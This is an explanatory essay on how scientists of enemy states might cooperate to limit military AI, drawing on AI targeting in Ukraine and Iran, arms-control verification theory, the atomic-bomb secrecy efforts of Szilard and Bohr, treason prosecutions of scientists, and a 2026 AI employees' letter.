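# Cooperation between scientists of enemy states to limit military AI in wartime

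## What it would mean to limit an enemy's AI system together

Arms control is agreement between states to restrict the weapons they build, keep or use. For enemy states with artificial intelligence (AI), it would mean that engineers and researchers on both sides help restrict what an offensive AI system may do, and help each government check that the other complies. An offensive AI system is software based on machine learning that selects, plans or carries out physical or digital attacks for a military. Its reach is what it can or may attack, where, for how long, and with how much human approval. There is no public record of belligerents, meaning states that are fighting each other, running such an arrangement for AI. The American and Chinese statements on military AI come from rivals, meaning states that compete but are at peace. Any account of the subject therefore relies mostly on experience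 with older weapons and on theories of why states so seldom agree to limit them.

Suppose two neighbouring states are at war. Both use software to find targets in drone and satellite images, and both use AI agents to break into the other's computer networks. Engineers on each side particularly fear an attack on the power grid that cuts off hospitals. Each army can do this to the other, so neither expects to gain an advantage from it, and the engineers want to rule it out while the rest of the war goes on. They can probably agree on the wording of a ban, but proving compliance is harder. To show that its attack program leaves hospital power alone, one side would have to let the enemy inspect the program, which would reveal the security flaws it uses to enter the enemy's networks. The enemy would start fixing those flaws the same day.

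### AI in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East

Radio jamming has driven much of the development of AI for drones in Ukraine, because it cuts the link between a drone and its pilot shortly before impact. Many Ukrainian drones now have a "target lock". El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes how the operator marks a target and the software keeps following it after the signal is lost. The Hornet, an attack drone in Ukrainian service, has this function. But *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites experts who say Ukraine can also launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and leave the software to find Russian equipment there. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, maintains in El HuffPost that humans are still significantly involved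 in using every system now in the field, above all in choosing the target. The two descriptions are consistent if choosing an area to search counts as choosing a target, and a rule on human approval would first have to specify whether it does.

Russia is moving the same way. On 2 December 2026 it struck Kyiv with drones that guide themselves, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator. But Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects armies to keep their operators, since a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may go wrong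 and endanger civilians or its own side. President Zelenskyy, however, has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, as Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

The best-known AI systems in the Middle East draw up lists of targets. Israel's Lavender and Gospel do so from satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. The United States uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges satellite, radar and drone data, ranks targets and recommends weapons. Military Times reports that it helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

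One of the missiles that day destroyed a primary school in Minab. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An American database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The sources in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blame the analysts who overlooked the school. Officials who know the unpublished Pentagon inquiry also blame haste and heavy reliance on AI, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The newspaper also cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who said of the military's AI systems in general that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. These accounts are compatible, because people left an error in the data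 and a fast system carried it forward. But if American officials still argue about the software's role, an Iranian engineer who can examine only the crater cannot establish it.

### What a limit could cover, and who could see it

Agreed limits on reach could take at least six forms. The last concerns compute, the processing power needed to train or run an AI model, which engineers count in arithmetic operations.

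| Limit on | Example of a rule | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | No attacks on hospitals or their power supply | The damage, afterwards. Whether it was a choice or an error, and whose, stays hidden. |
| Area | No search for targets outside a marked zone | Where drones fly and fall. For digital attacks, only the machines on which defenders find the code. |
| Duration | The weapon disables itself after two hours | How long a drone stays in the air. A sleeping program in a network looks much like a dead one. |
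| Human approval | A person confirms every strike | Almost nothing, since the confirmation happens inside a command post. |
| Self-spreading | Attack code may not copy itself to new machines | Copies on computers that the outsider can examine, once they have arrived. |
| Training compute | No training run above an agreed size | Large data centres, their power supply and perhaps their chip purchases, but not the purpose of a run. |

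Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreed limit. An access arrangement sets out who may inspect what, when and with which instruments, and who keeps the data. Software makes both difficult, because a bomb that recognises its targets can look exactly like one that does not.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, sets out four approaches to verifying limits on military AI. States could let inspectors examine the software, but an army can install a new version after they leave, far faster than it could build new missiles. States could instead limit something visible, for example by banning all small armed drones, not only those that use AI. Cold War treaties did this when they banned whole classes of missile regardless of warhead. This works,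 but it requires states to give up more than the weapons that worried them. States could also make rules for outward behaviour, such as how an unmanned warship acts near other ships, or restrict the chips used to run AI.

Some steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, reduce misunderstanding without limiting any weapons. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures.

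### Who would do the cooperating

Engineers who act on their own can publish, refuse work, or write to colleagues on the enemy side, but in wartime they risk prosecution for it. They cannot let anyone into a military site. Other scientists hold no office but talk to the enemy's experts with their government's permission, in what is called a Track II dialogue. They can try out ideas that neither government would yet endorse and pass on the results, but their agreements bind nobody. Scientists who serve as officials can commit a government and open a facility, as far as their instructions allow.

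The person who knows best how to restrict an AI system may need their employer's consent as well as a state's. The Belfer Center notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models but later dropped the bans, and that governments increasingly rely on such firms for expertise.

Cooperation can be close or distant. In coordination, each side disables the same function in its own software without showing the other any code, and the two sides don't have to communicate at all. CNAS counts American and Soviet restraint over the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation, as a case without a formal agreement. In collaboration, engineers from both states design a test, lock or measuring device together. This can produce much better evidence of compliance, but it also teaches each side how the other thinks, which may be useful to their armies.

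### Why the inspection itself is the obstacle

The trouble with opening the attack program to the enemy is an instance of a general problem that *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models formally. The paper starts from the puzzle that two states could save the expense of arming by negotiating the same outcome without it, yet rarely do. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can always let inspectors in.

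In the model, state B may arm and state A may watch. In each round the two divide something worth 1. B can pay a cost k to try for a new weapon. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes known at once. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ, which is lower when A has only its spies and satellites and higher when B admits inspectors. Under a deal B does not arm, A offers B better terms, and any cheating that A detects ends the arrangement. In slightly simplified notation, B has reason to comply if

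δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(G − P) − k

The right side is B's incentive to cheat. G is what B could expect from a conflict once it has the weapon, P is what B gets if A catches and punishes it, and the cost of trying is subtracted. The left side is what B risks by cheating, which is S, the value the deal saves the two sides, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. Better monitoring makes the condition easier to meet, so there is a minimum level of τ that satisfies it. If A's own intelligence reaches that level, the two sides can make a "closed deal" without inspectors.

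If it does not, B has to open up, and a second condition applies. Inspectors see more than the forbidden weapon. What they see may raise X, the value A could expect from attacking B while B is open. With N for what B gets when there is no deal, the condition is

1 + δX − k + δ[λG + (1 − λ)N] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left side is the sum of what the two could get by walking away, A by attacking and B by shutting the inspectors out and arming. The right side is the total they have to divide. As monitoring becomes more open, X rises, and past some point A gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. B foresees this and refuses. So there is also a highest level of openness that B can tolerate, and a deal with inspectors is possible only if the lowest useful level is below it. This conflict between proving compliance and staying safe is called the transparency–security trade-off.

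As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, so that there is 10 in total to divide, and let k be 0.05, λ 0.1, G 6, and both P and N 3. The deal then saves about 0.26 in arming costs, and B stays honest only if A would catch about 92% of failed attempts. Suppose inspectors can do this. If their visits raise A's prospects in an attack from 6 to 6.7, the second condition holds, with a sum of 9.95 against a limit of 10. If the visits raise them to 7, a gain of one sixth, the sum is 10.22 and no deal exists. Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, however strong the temptation to cheat.

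The theory was tested on three settings whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In one of the three, Iraq between 1990 and 2003, the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he slept in the palaces that inspectors needed to search. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

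Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft. Limits on those would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were.

In two Cold War cases, arms control talks failed at first and later succeeded. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded. Coe and Vaynman argue that this was because satellites had by then made inspectors unnecessary. The first talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, stalled over an American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time, which American officials eventually decided they could not accept themselves. In the second round, the United States asked for access to a single missile factory, where a sensor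 would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of the others. Equipment that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer is called an information barrier. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds, concluding that their generals resisted inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. So how severe the trade-off seems is partly a matter of belief, and those who report it to a government may have their own reasons for exaggerating. Open societies face this trade-off too. In 1984, as the appendix by Coe and Vaynman documents, American intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department all opposed chemical weapons inspections that would have let the Soviet Union demand entry to unrelated secret sites.

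Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the problem if both sides trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. The infiltration of the inspectors in Iraq is a reason to doubt this. The problem is probably worse between states already at war than in the model, which ends once conflict begins. An army at war doesn't have to decide whether to attack, and it can use an inspector's findings the same day.

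### Why AI is harder to limit than a missile

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see. Military and civilian uses of nuclear material are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but the industry is small and isolated, and states accepted intrusive inspection of it. Warships are widespread but easy to recognise, and states limited them without inspectors.

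Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are in use everywhere and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Their examples are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they found covering such a technology is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons.

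Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to land in the dead zone too. They are extrapolating, because their data left out enabling technologies and AI is largely one of those. The extrapolation is still plausible, given that Maven runs partly on Claude, a commercial language model. Their explanation of SALT also differs from the one in Coe and Vaynman's earlier paper, although Jane Vaynman co-wrote both. They argue that the talks succeeded because the Soviet Union had begun to put its military missiles in silos, where nobody could mistake them for space rockets, and that better satellites had little to do with it. If they are right, states could make some AI weapons easier to limit by building and deploying them in ways that look different from civilian products.

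As a fallback, Vaynman and Volpe propose that states regulate what AI systems do rather than their capabilities. Nobody would then need to see the code, but a state could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

### Which limits have held in war

Rules about how weapons may be used have a poor record in wartime. The historical survey by CNAS finds that states mostly kept outright bans but broke limits that allowed a weapon for some purposes but not others. Early in the twentieth century, governments accepted submarines and bombers but tried to restrict attacks on merchant ships and cities. Both restrictions collapsed, partly because commanders could not comply in practice. For example, a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship gave up its main protection.

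Bans on exploding bullets and on lasers designed to blind permanently have lasted, but those weapons offered little that armies could not get by other means, and the laser ban still allows devices that dazzle temporarily. The ban on poison gas has also survived, even though gas is useful in war because the threat of it alone forces troops to fight in masks. It survived largely because states feared retaliation. Germany killed people with gas on a large scale in the Second World War, but never used it against a power that could retaliate with gas.

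This kind of restraint breaks down easily. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared reprisals. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake, and Britain retaliated. A targeting system that makes an error like the one at Minab could end an agreement the same way, even if neither side had decided to break it.

CNAS also lists the bans on landmines and cluster munitions among the successes. That judgement now looks weaker for cluster munitions. Wan, Tefera and colleagues point out in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that Russia and Ukraine have both used them openly. Russia, China and the United States did not sign the ban.

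Experts differ somewhat on how much formal checking a limit needs. CNAS argues that states only need some way to see whether others are complying, and cites the 1925 protocol against gas, which has no inspectors. Wan and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021, found that nearly 40% have no oversight, and consider those the fragile ones. They also found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

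Both armies have hospitals, so fear of retaliation gives each a reason to follow the engineers' rule about hospital power. But a grid supplies hospitals and barracks over the same lines, so an army that sincerely meant to comply might fail, much as the submarine captains did. A flat ban on attacking the grid would be easier to obey and check, but each army would have to give up a target it wants.

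## Scientists acting without their governments, from the atomic bomb to today

Engineers on opposing sides of a war could promise each other to protect hospitals from attack, without involving either army. Nuclear physicists considered such promises between 1939 and 1944, when they understood the atomic bomb better than any government did. Their attempts are probably the closest precedent for private efforts to restrain a new weapon, although at most one was an offer between scientists on opposing sides.

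### Szilard's campaign against publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began looking for a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In such a reaction, each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others, and Szilard saw early that this could make a bomb. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that the leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought the reaction unworkable and secrecy alien to science.

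The matter became urgent in January 1939, when news reached New York that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If fission released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Paris two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

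Szilard and Fermi had found the same at Columbia. As they finished writing up their results, Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality but gave way to the majority. On 31 March Szilard and another refugee, Victor Weisskopf, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the submission date would establish who had been first. The journals would delay printing, and manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

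The scheme came close to working. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute to wait. But on 7 April Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish. The American government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes his refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart found more reasons in the French physicists' recollections. The request had come from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia, not from Fermi or Bohr. The French physicists worried that others might publish first and that they could then lose the money they needed for research on nuclear power. They also thought copies would probably reach Germany anyway. In addition, a news agency had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French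 result.

Szilard still wanted the Americans to keep withholding their results. They could read the French papers without revealing their own work, and he expected Joliot-Curie to change his mind. Columbia's senior physicist judged this hopeless, and the Americans published too. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Some of them alerted the British government, the German education ministry and the German War Office.

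Szilard never asked German physicists to join his secrecy plan, because he wanted to keep the results from them. The plan tested only whether scientists on the same side could exercise restraint together. It failed over credit, money and mistrust, even though those scientists all feared Hitler. Engineers from two countries at war would face the same problems and would have good reason to mistrust each other.

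### What the later secrecy achieved

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists kept publishing into 1940. Szilard asked a government committee for help, and an admiral there suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on nuclear reactor design and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists, whose careers depended on the papers he wanted withheld.

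The most important result they withheld concerned carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs hardly any. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he complied when his superior at Columbia made the same request. Later that year German physicists measured the absorption themselves and got it wrong. They gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to judge, and nobody at Columbia could have known that the Germans would make the mistake.

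In June 1940 a paper from Berkeley revealed the first step towards making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. The physicists who wrote it had not noticed the connection. After other physicists protested, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send every paper on fission to a committee of scientists first. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, with no government involvement. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier. The German army's advance through France had changed minds. It also helped that Breit needed the consent of only a few editors, all in one country.

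The rule that hid fission results from Germany also showed the Soviet Union that there was something to hide. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist in the air force, looked through American and British journals and found that the well-known names in fission research had disappeared from them. He correctly concluded that these scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the British project, and it is uncertain how much Flyorov's letter contributed to the Soviet decision to resume uranium research that year.

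### Heisenberg's visit to Bohr

In September 1941, Werner Heisenberg, who led Germany's nuclear research, visited Bohr, his former mentor, in occupied Copenhagen. This is the one contact between enemies that may have been an offer of restraint. According to The New York Review of Books, Heisenberg told Bohr that atomic bombs were possible, that Germany had a programme, and that such weapons might settle a long war. The subject of their talk is not in dispute, but historians disagree about why Heisenberg raised it.

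After the war, Heisenberg claimed he had been secretly preventing a German bomb. According to Defense Media Network's summary of his account, he hoped Bohr could get nuclear scientists to halt work on the weapon. He set this out in a letter to Robert Jungk, who printed parts of it in the book *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*. The historian Gerald Holton, quoted in American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen*, points out that Jungk left out significant passages and that Heisenberg had warned his memory might deceive him. Bohr therefore reacted to a more confident account than Heisenberg had written.

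Bohr drafted several replies to Heisenberg but sent none. In one he wrote that he was "greatly amazed to see how much your memory has deceived you". *New letters expose war-time secrets* (Durrani, 2002) reports that, as Bohr remembered it, Heisenberg had spent two years working intensely on a bomb and was convinced that Germany would win. Bohr did not believe that German physicists had tried to prevent the weapon. His family released the drafts and related notes in February 2002, ten years earlier than planned, according to the Niels Bohr Archive.

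The drafts are useful evidence because Bohr was writing only for Heisenberg. But most of them date from 1957 or later, as Physics Today's *Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* (2002) notes, so they too record memories at least sixteen years old. Gottstein (2002), in *New insights*, considers the two accounts complementary. Gottstein worked at the Munich institute named after Heisenberg, which is a reason for some caution, but the suggestion is plausible. A German who spoke openly about a secret weapons project in an occupied country risked his life. Heisenberg may have hinted at restraint so cautiously that Bohr heard only the part about the bomb.

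Even if Heisenberg's version is entirely true, Bohr could do very little with the offer. He could not visit a German laboratory to see whether work had stopped, and he had no authority over physicists in Britain or America. He could, however, pass on that Germany had a programme. Two years later he escaped and joined the American bomb project.

### Bohr's appeal for openness in 1944

Bohr's own attempt at restraint concerned the Soviet Union, then an ally of Britain and America. He expected Soviet physicists to build a bomb within a few years whatever the Western powers did. He therefore wanted Britain and America to tell Stalin about their project before they used the bomb, without giving technical details, and to propose joint control. In a memorandum to President Roosevelt in July 1944, he acknowledged that control would require states to be open about their industry and even their military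 preparations. He thought they would accept this only in return for a guarantee of their common security.

Bohr had meanwhile received a letter from Pyotr Kapitsa, a Soviet physicist and old friend, inviting him to settle in Moscow. He showed it to British security officials and cleared his friendly reply with them. Churchill was hostile when they met in May. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic in August, but in September he and Churchill signed a note at Hyde Park that rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb. In the same note, they ordered inquiries into Bohr, despite his openness about the letter, to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

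The secrecy Churchill was defending had already failed, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Bohr was right that the bomb could not be kept secret, but it is much less clear that telling Stalin about the project would have prevented the arms race, since he already knew about it and might have taken the news as a threat.

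### Why such promises did not bind states

A promise not to publish is easy to check because any violation appears in print, but a promise not to build a bomb is much harder to check when neither side has spies or inspectors in the other's laboratories. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this means that τ, the chance of detecting a failed attempt to cheat, is close to zero. If τ is zero in the invented example from the previous section, cheating is worth about 0.22 and puts only about 0.02 at risk.

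Physicists could promise not to work on an atomic bomb, but they could not stop their governments from building one. If Heisenberg had stopped working, the German army could have appointed someone else, and neither Hitler nor Churchill had promised anything. Scientists had the most influence while the knowledge was in their heads and in a few journals, but at that time most of them thought the danger was remote. Once they had convinced their governments that the danger was real, officials took over the decisions and treated contact with outsiders as a leak.

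According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their companies to resist the same pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

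### Treason charges against Russian scientists

Szilard broke no law by writing to Paris, but scientists in several countries can now go to prison for dealing with foreigners, even those who are not enemies. The largest set of cases is in Russia, which has prosecuted eleven specialists in hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). Most of the details below come from The Insider's *“Hypersonics case” becomes Russia’s largest treason case against scientists*.

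| Scientist | Outcome of the treason case |
|---|---|
| Vladimir Lapygin | Arrested in 2015 at 75; paroled at 79 |
| Viktor Kudryavtsev | Accused of passing secrets to a Belgian research institute; died in 2021 before any verdict |
| Roman Kovalev | Seven years, in 2020; left prison with terminal cancer in 2022 and died two weeks later |
| Anatoly Gubanov, Valery Golubkin | 12 years each, in 2023 |
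| Alexander Kuranov | Seven years, after testifying against colleagues |
| Dmitry Kolker | Taken from hospital to jail with terminal cancer in 2022; died within days |
| Anatoly Maslov | 14 years, in May 2024 |
| Alexander Shiplyuk | 15 years, in September 2024 |
| Valery Zvegintsev, Vladislav Galkin | 12.5 years each, in May 2026; appeal under way |

The trials are secret, so outsiders know little about the evidence. Golubkin's lawyer said the case was based on publicly available reports for a joint project with a European institute. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Open letter defends Russian scientists arrested for treason* reports that Shiplyuk and two colleagues were accused of giving China secret missile data, and that Shiplyuk replied that what he shared at a conference in Beijing was not classified. Zvegintsev and Galkin were probably on trial for an article on gas dynamics in an Iranian journal,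 according to sources of the news agency TASS cited in The Moscow Times' *Novosibirsk Court Jails 2 Hypersonic Researchers for Treason* (2026). China and Iran are both on good terms with Russia.

Official clearance apparently did not protect Russian scientists from prosecution. The Straits Times' *Two more Russian hypersonic scientists are convicted of treason* reports that, according to supporters, Russian security services had approved the men's publications and travel in advance. Ivan Pavlov, a Russian defence lawyer, told the news site T-invariant that investigators went through lists of past international projects and judged them again by new standards. Pavlov has an interest in this account, but it fits the known cases.

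In May 2023, colleagues at the Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk published an open letter on the institute's website defending three of the arrested men, Maslov, Shiplyuk and Zvegintsev, as innocent. They warned that the arrests were driving young people out of the field and wrote, "We simply don't understand how to continue our craft" (translated by The Moscow Times, 2023). Courts later convicted all three men.

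Zvegintsev, who is 82, and Galkin deny the charges. The trial court left them under house arrest until the sentence takes effect, according to Kommersant's *Назначена дата рассмотрения жалобы на приговор сибирским ученым по делу о госизмене*. Their appeal opened on 29 October 2026, but the judges adjourned it the same day so that doctors could examine Galkin. His relatives say he is too ill for prison, Kommersant's *Медэкспертиза назначена осужденному за госизмену сибирскому физику* (2026) reports. The arrests have continued, and in July a Moscow judge ordered a space researcher detained on a treason charge, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026).

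### American and Chinese restrictions

The United States has been milder but has also prosecuted academics. From November 2018 to February 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese theft of technology. It charged most of the academics with hiding Chinese funding or posts, and few with passing secrets. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of false statements and tax offences, for which he served two days in jail and six months of house arrest. Several other cases failed. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen of MIT, a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, and in 2024 an appeals court overturned the last conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas. The department closed the programme after critics accused it of singling out scientists of Chinese descent, but the laws behind the charges are still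 in force.

American export rules matter more for joint technical work, because they cover knowledge as well as goods. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's country. Stricter rules cover weapons, and engineers need a licence even to help a foreigner design one. In 2009 a court sentenced J. Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison for letting a Chinese student and an Iranian student work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. The rules mostly exempt published research.

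China revised its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests" as well as state secrets. The law leaves officials to decide which material qualifies. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed government approval to go abroad. By September the requirement covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources.

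### Which rules would apply in wartime

If an engineer secretly worked with enemy engineers on a filter to keep attack software away from hospital power supplies, the following rules would matter most.

| Rule | What it covers | Would it apply to the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Treason, United States | Giving an enemy aid and comfort | Perhaps. Prosecutors must prove an intent to betray and, without a confession in court, need two witnesses to the same act. |
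| Espionage Act, United States | Passing on closely held defence information | Yes, once the engineer explains how the attack software works. The maximum penalty in wartime is death. |
| Export rules, United States | Sharing controlled technology, or helping foreigners with weapons, without a licence | Yes, in peace as in war. Each violation can bring 20 years in prison. |
| Article 275 (treason), Russia | Passing on state secrets, or helping a foreign state against Russia's security | Yes, possibly even if no secret changes hands. The penalty is 12 years to life. |
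| Article 275.1, Russia | Confidential cooperation with a foreign state against Russia's security | Yes, if a court decides that the filter weakens Russia. The maximum is eight years. |
| Espionage laws, China | Giving foreigners state secrets or data related to national security | Yes. A map of which lines supply which hospitals might be enough. |

Good intentions would help the engineer mainly against the American treason charge. Under most of the other rules, the filter's humanitarian purpose would be at best a reason for leniency. The practical way around these laws is to get permission from the engineer's own government, which American and Soviet scientists had when they worked at each other's nuclear test sites in the 1980s. The Russian cases suggest that even this permission may not protect the engineer if a later government takes a different view of the work.

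### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

Writing to one's own government is much safer. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading American AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and the statement does not mention weapons. None of the laws above restricts it, because it shares no technology.

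akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 names on the first day. All but 18 of the signers worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The total soon reached 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. One count in the same article puts the share of staff who signed at nearly 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so this was hardly a revolt. Even so, 267 people on the first day's list signed anonymously.

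The signers disagree about China. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in the United States and China, and at all the companies, see that the others also want to slow down. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough to start with. One anonymous Meta employee was worried about AI agents that attack hospitals and other public infrastructure around the clock.

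Klingner's argument requires Chinese engineers to show what they think, which is the letter's weakest point. According to Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, the Chinese government showed no sign of wanting to slow down when the letter appeared, although it has joined safety talks with Washington. Whether engineers at DeepSeek agree with their government is unknown. Flyorov could learn something from the silence of American physicists because they had always published before. An engineer who needs permission to take a holiday abroad would probably stay silent about a foreign petition whether or not they supported it, so their silence is almost no evidence either way.

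An anonymous signature would not solve this. The organisers would have to confirm that the signer really worked at a Chinese company, and the record of that check would endanger the signer if it leaked. Readers in Washington might also suspect that the Chinese government had arranged the signature to encourage an American slowdown.

Staff in one country can still change what their own government asks for, and their employers' endorsement probably makes officials more willing to listen. They can also refuse particular military work, though that limits only their own side's systems and only until another company takes the contract. They may best help people who cannot sign by designing ways of checking compliance with a limit and publishing them, as far as export rules allow. A Chinese engineer could then test a design for weaknesses and recommend it to a ministry in Beijing without writing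 to anyone abroad.

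## American and Soviet scientists at each other's nuclear test sites

Between 1986 and 1989, American and Soviet scientists set up instruments around each other's nuclear test sites and on a Soviet warship to test how well each side could check limits on the other's weapons. Unlike Szilard, they had the consent of the governments whose secrets were at risk. That consent was much easier to get because the two countries were rivals but not at war.

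### The dispute over three or seven inspections

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed visits to check for secret tests. Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation, and both sides knew that inspectors could also spy.

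The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed later in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have needed inspectors. Better seismometers would have reduced the number of suspicious tremors, but a government would still have had to decide how many unexplained ones to accept.

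### What a seismometer shows

In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists did not choose this limit either. The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. They think 150 was chosen mainly because it disrupted the American weapons programme least. The Senate did not approve the treaty for 16 years, though both governments said they were observing it.

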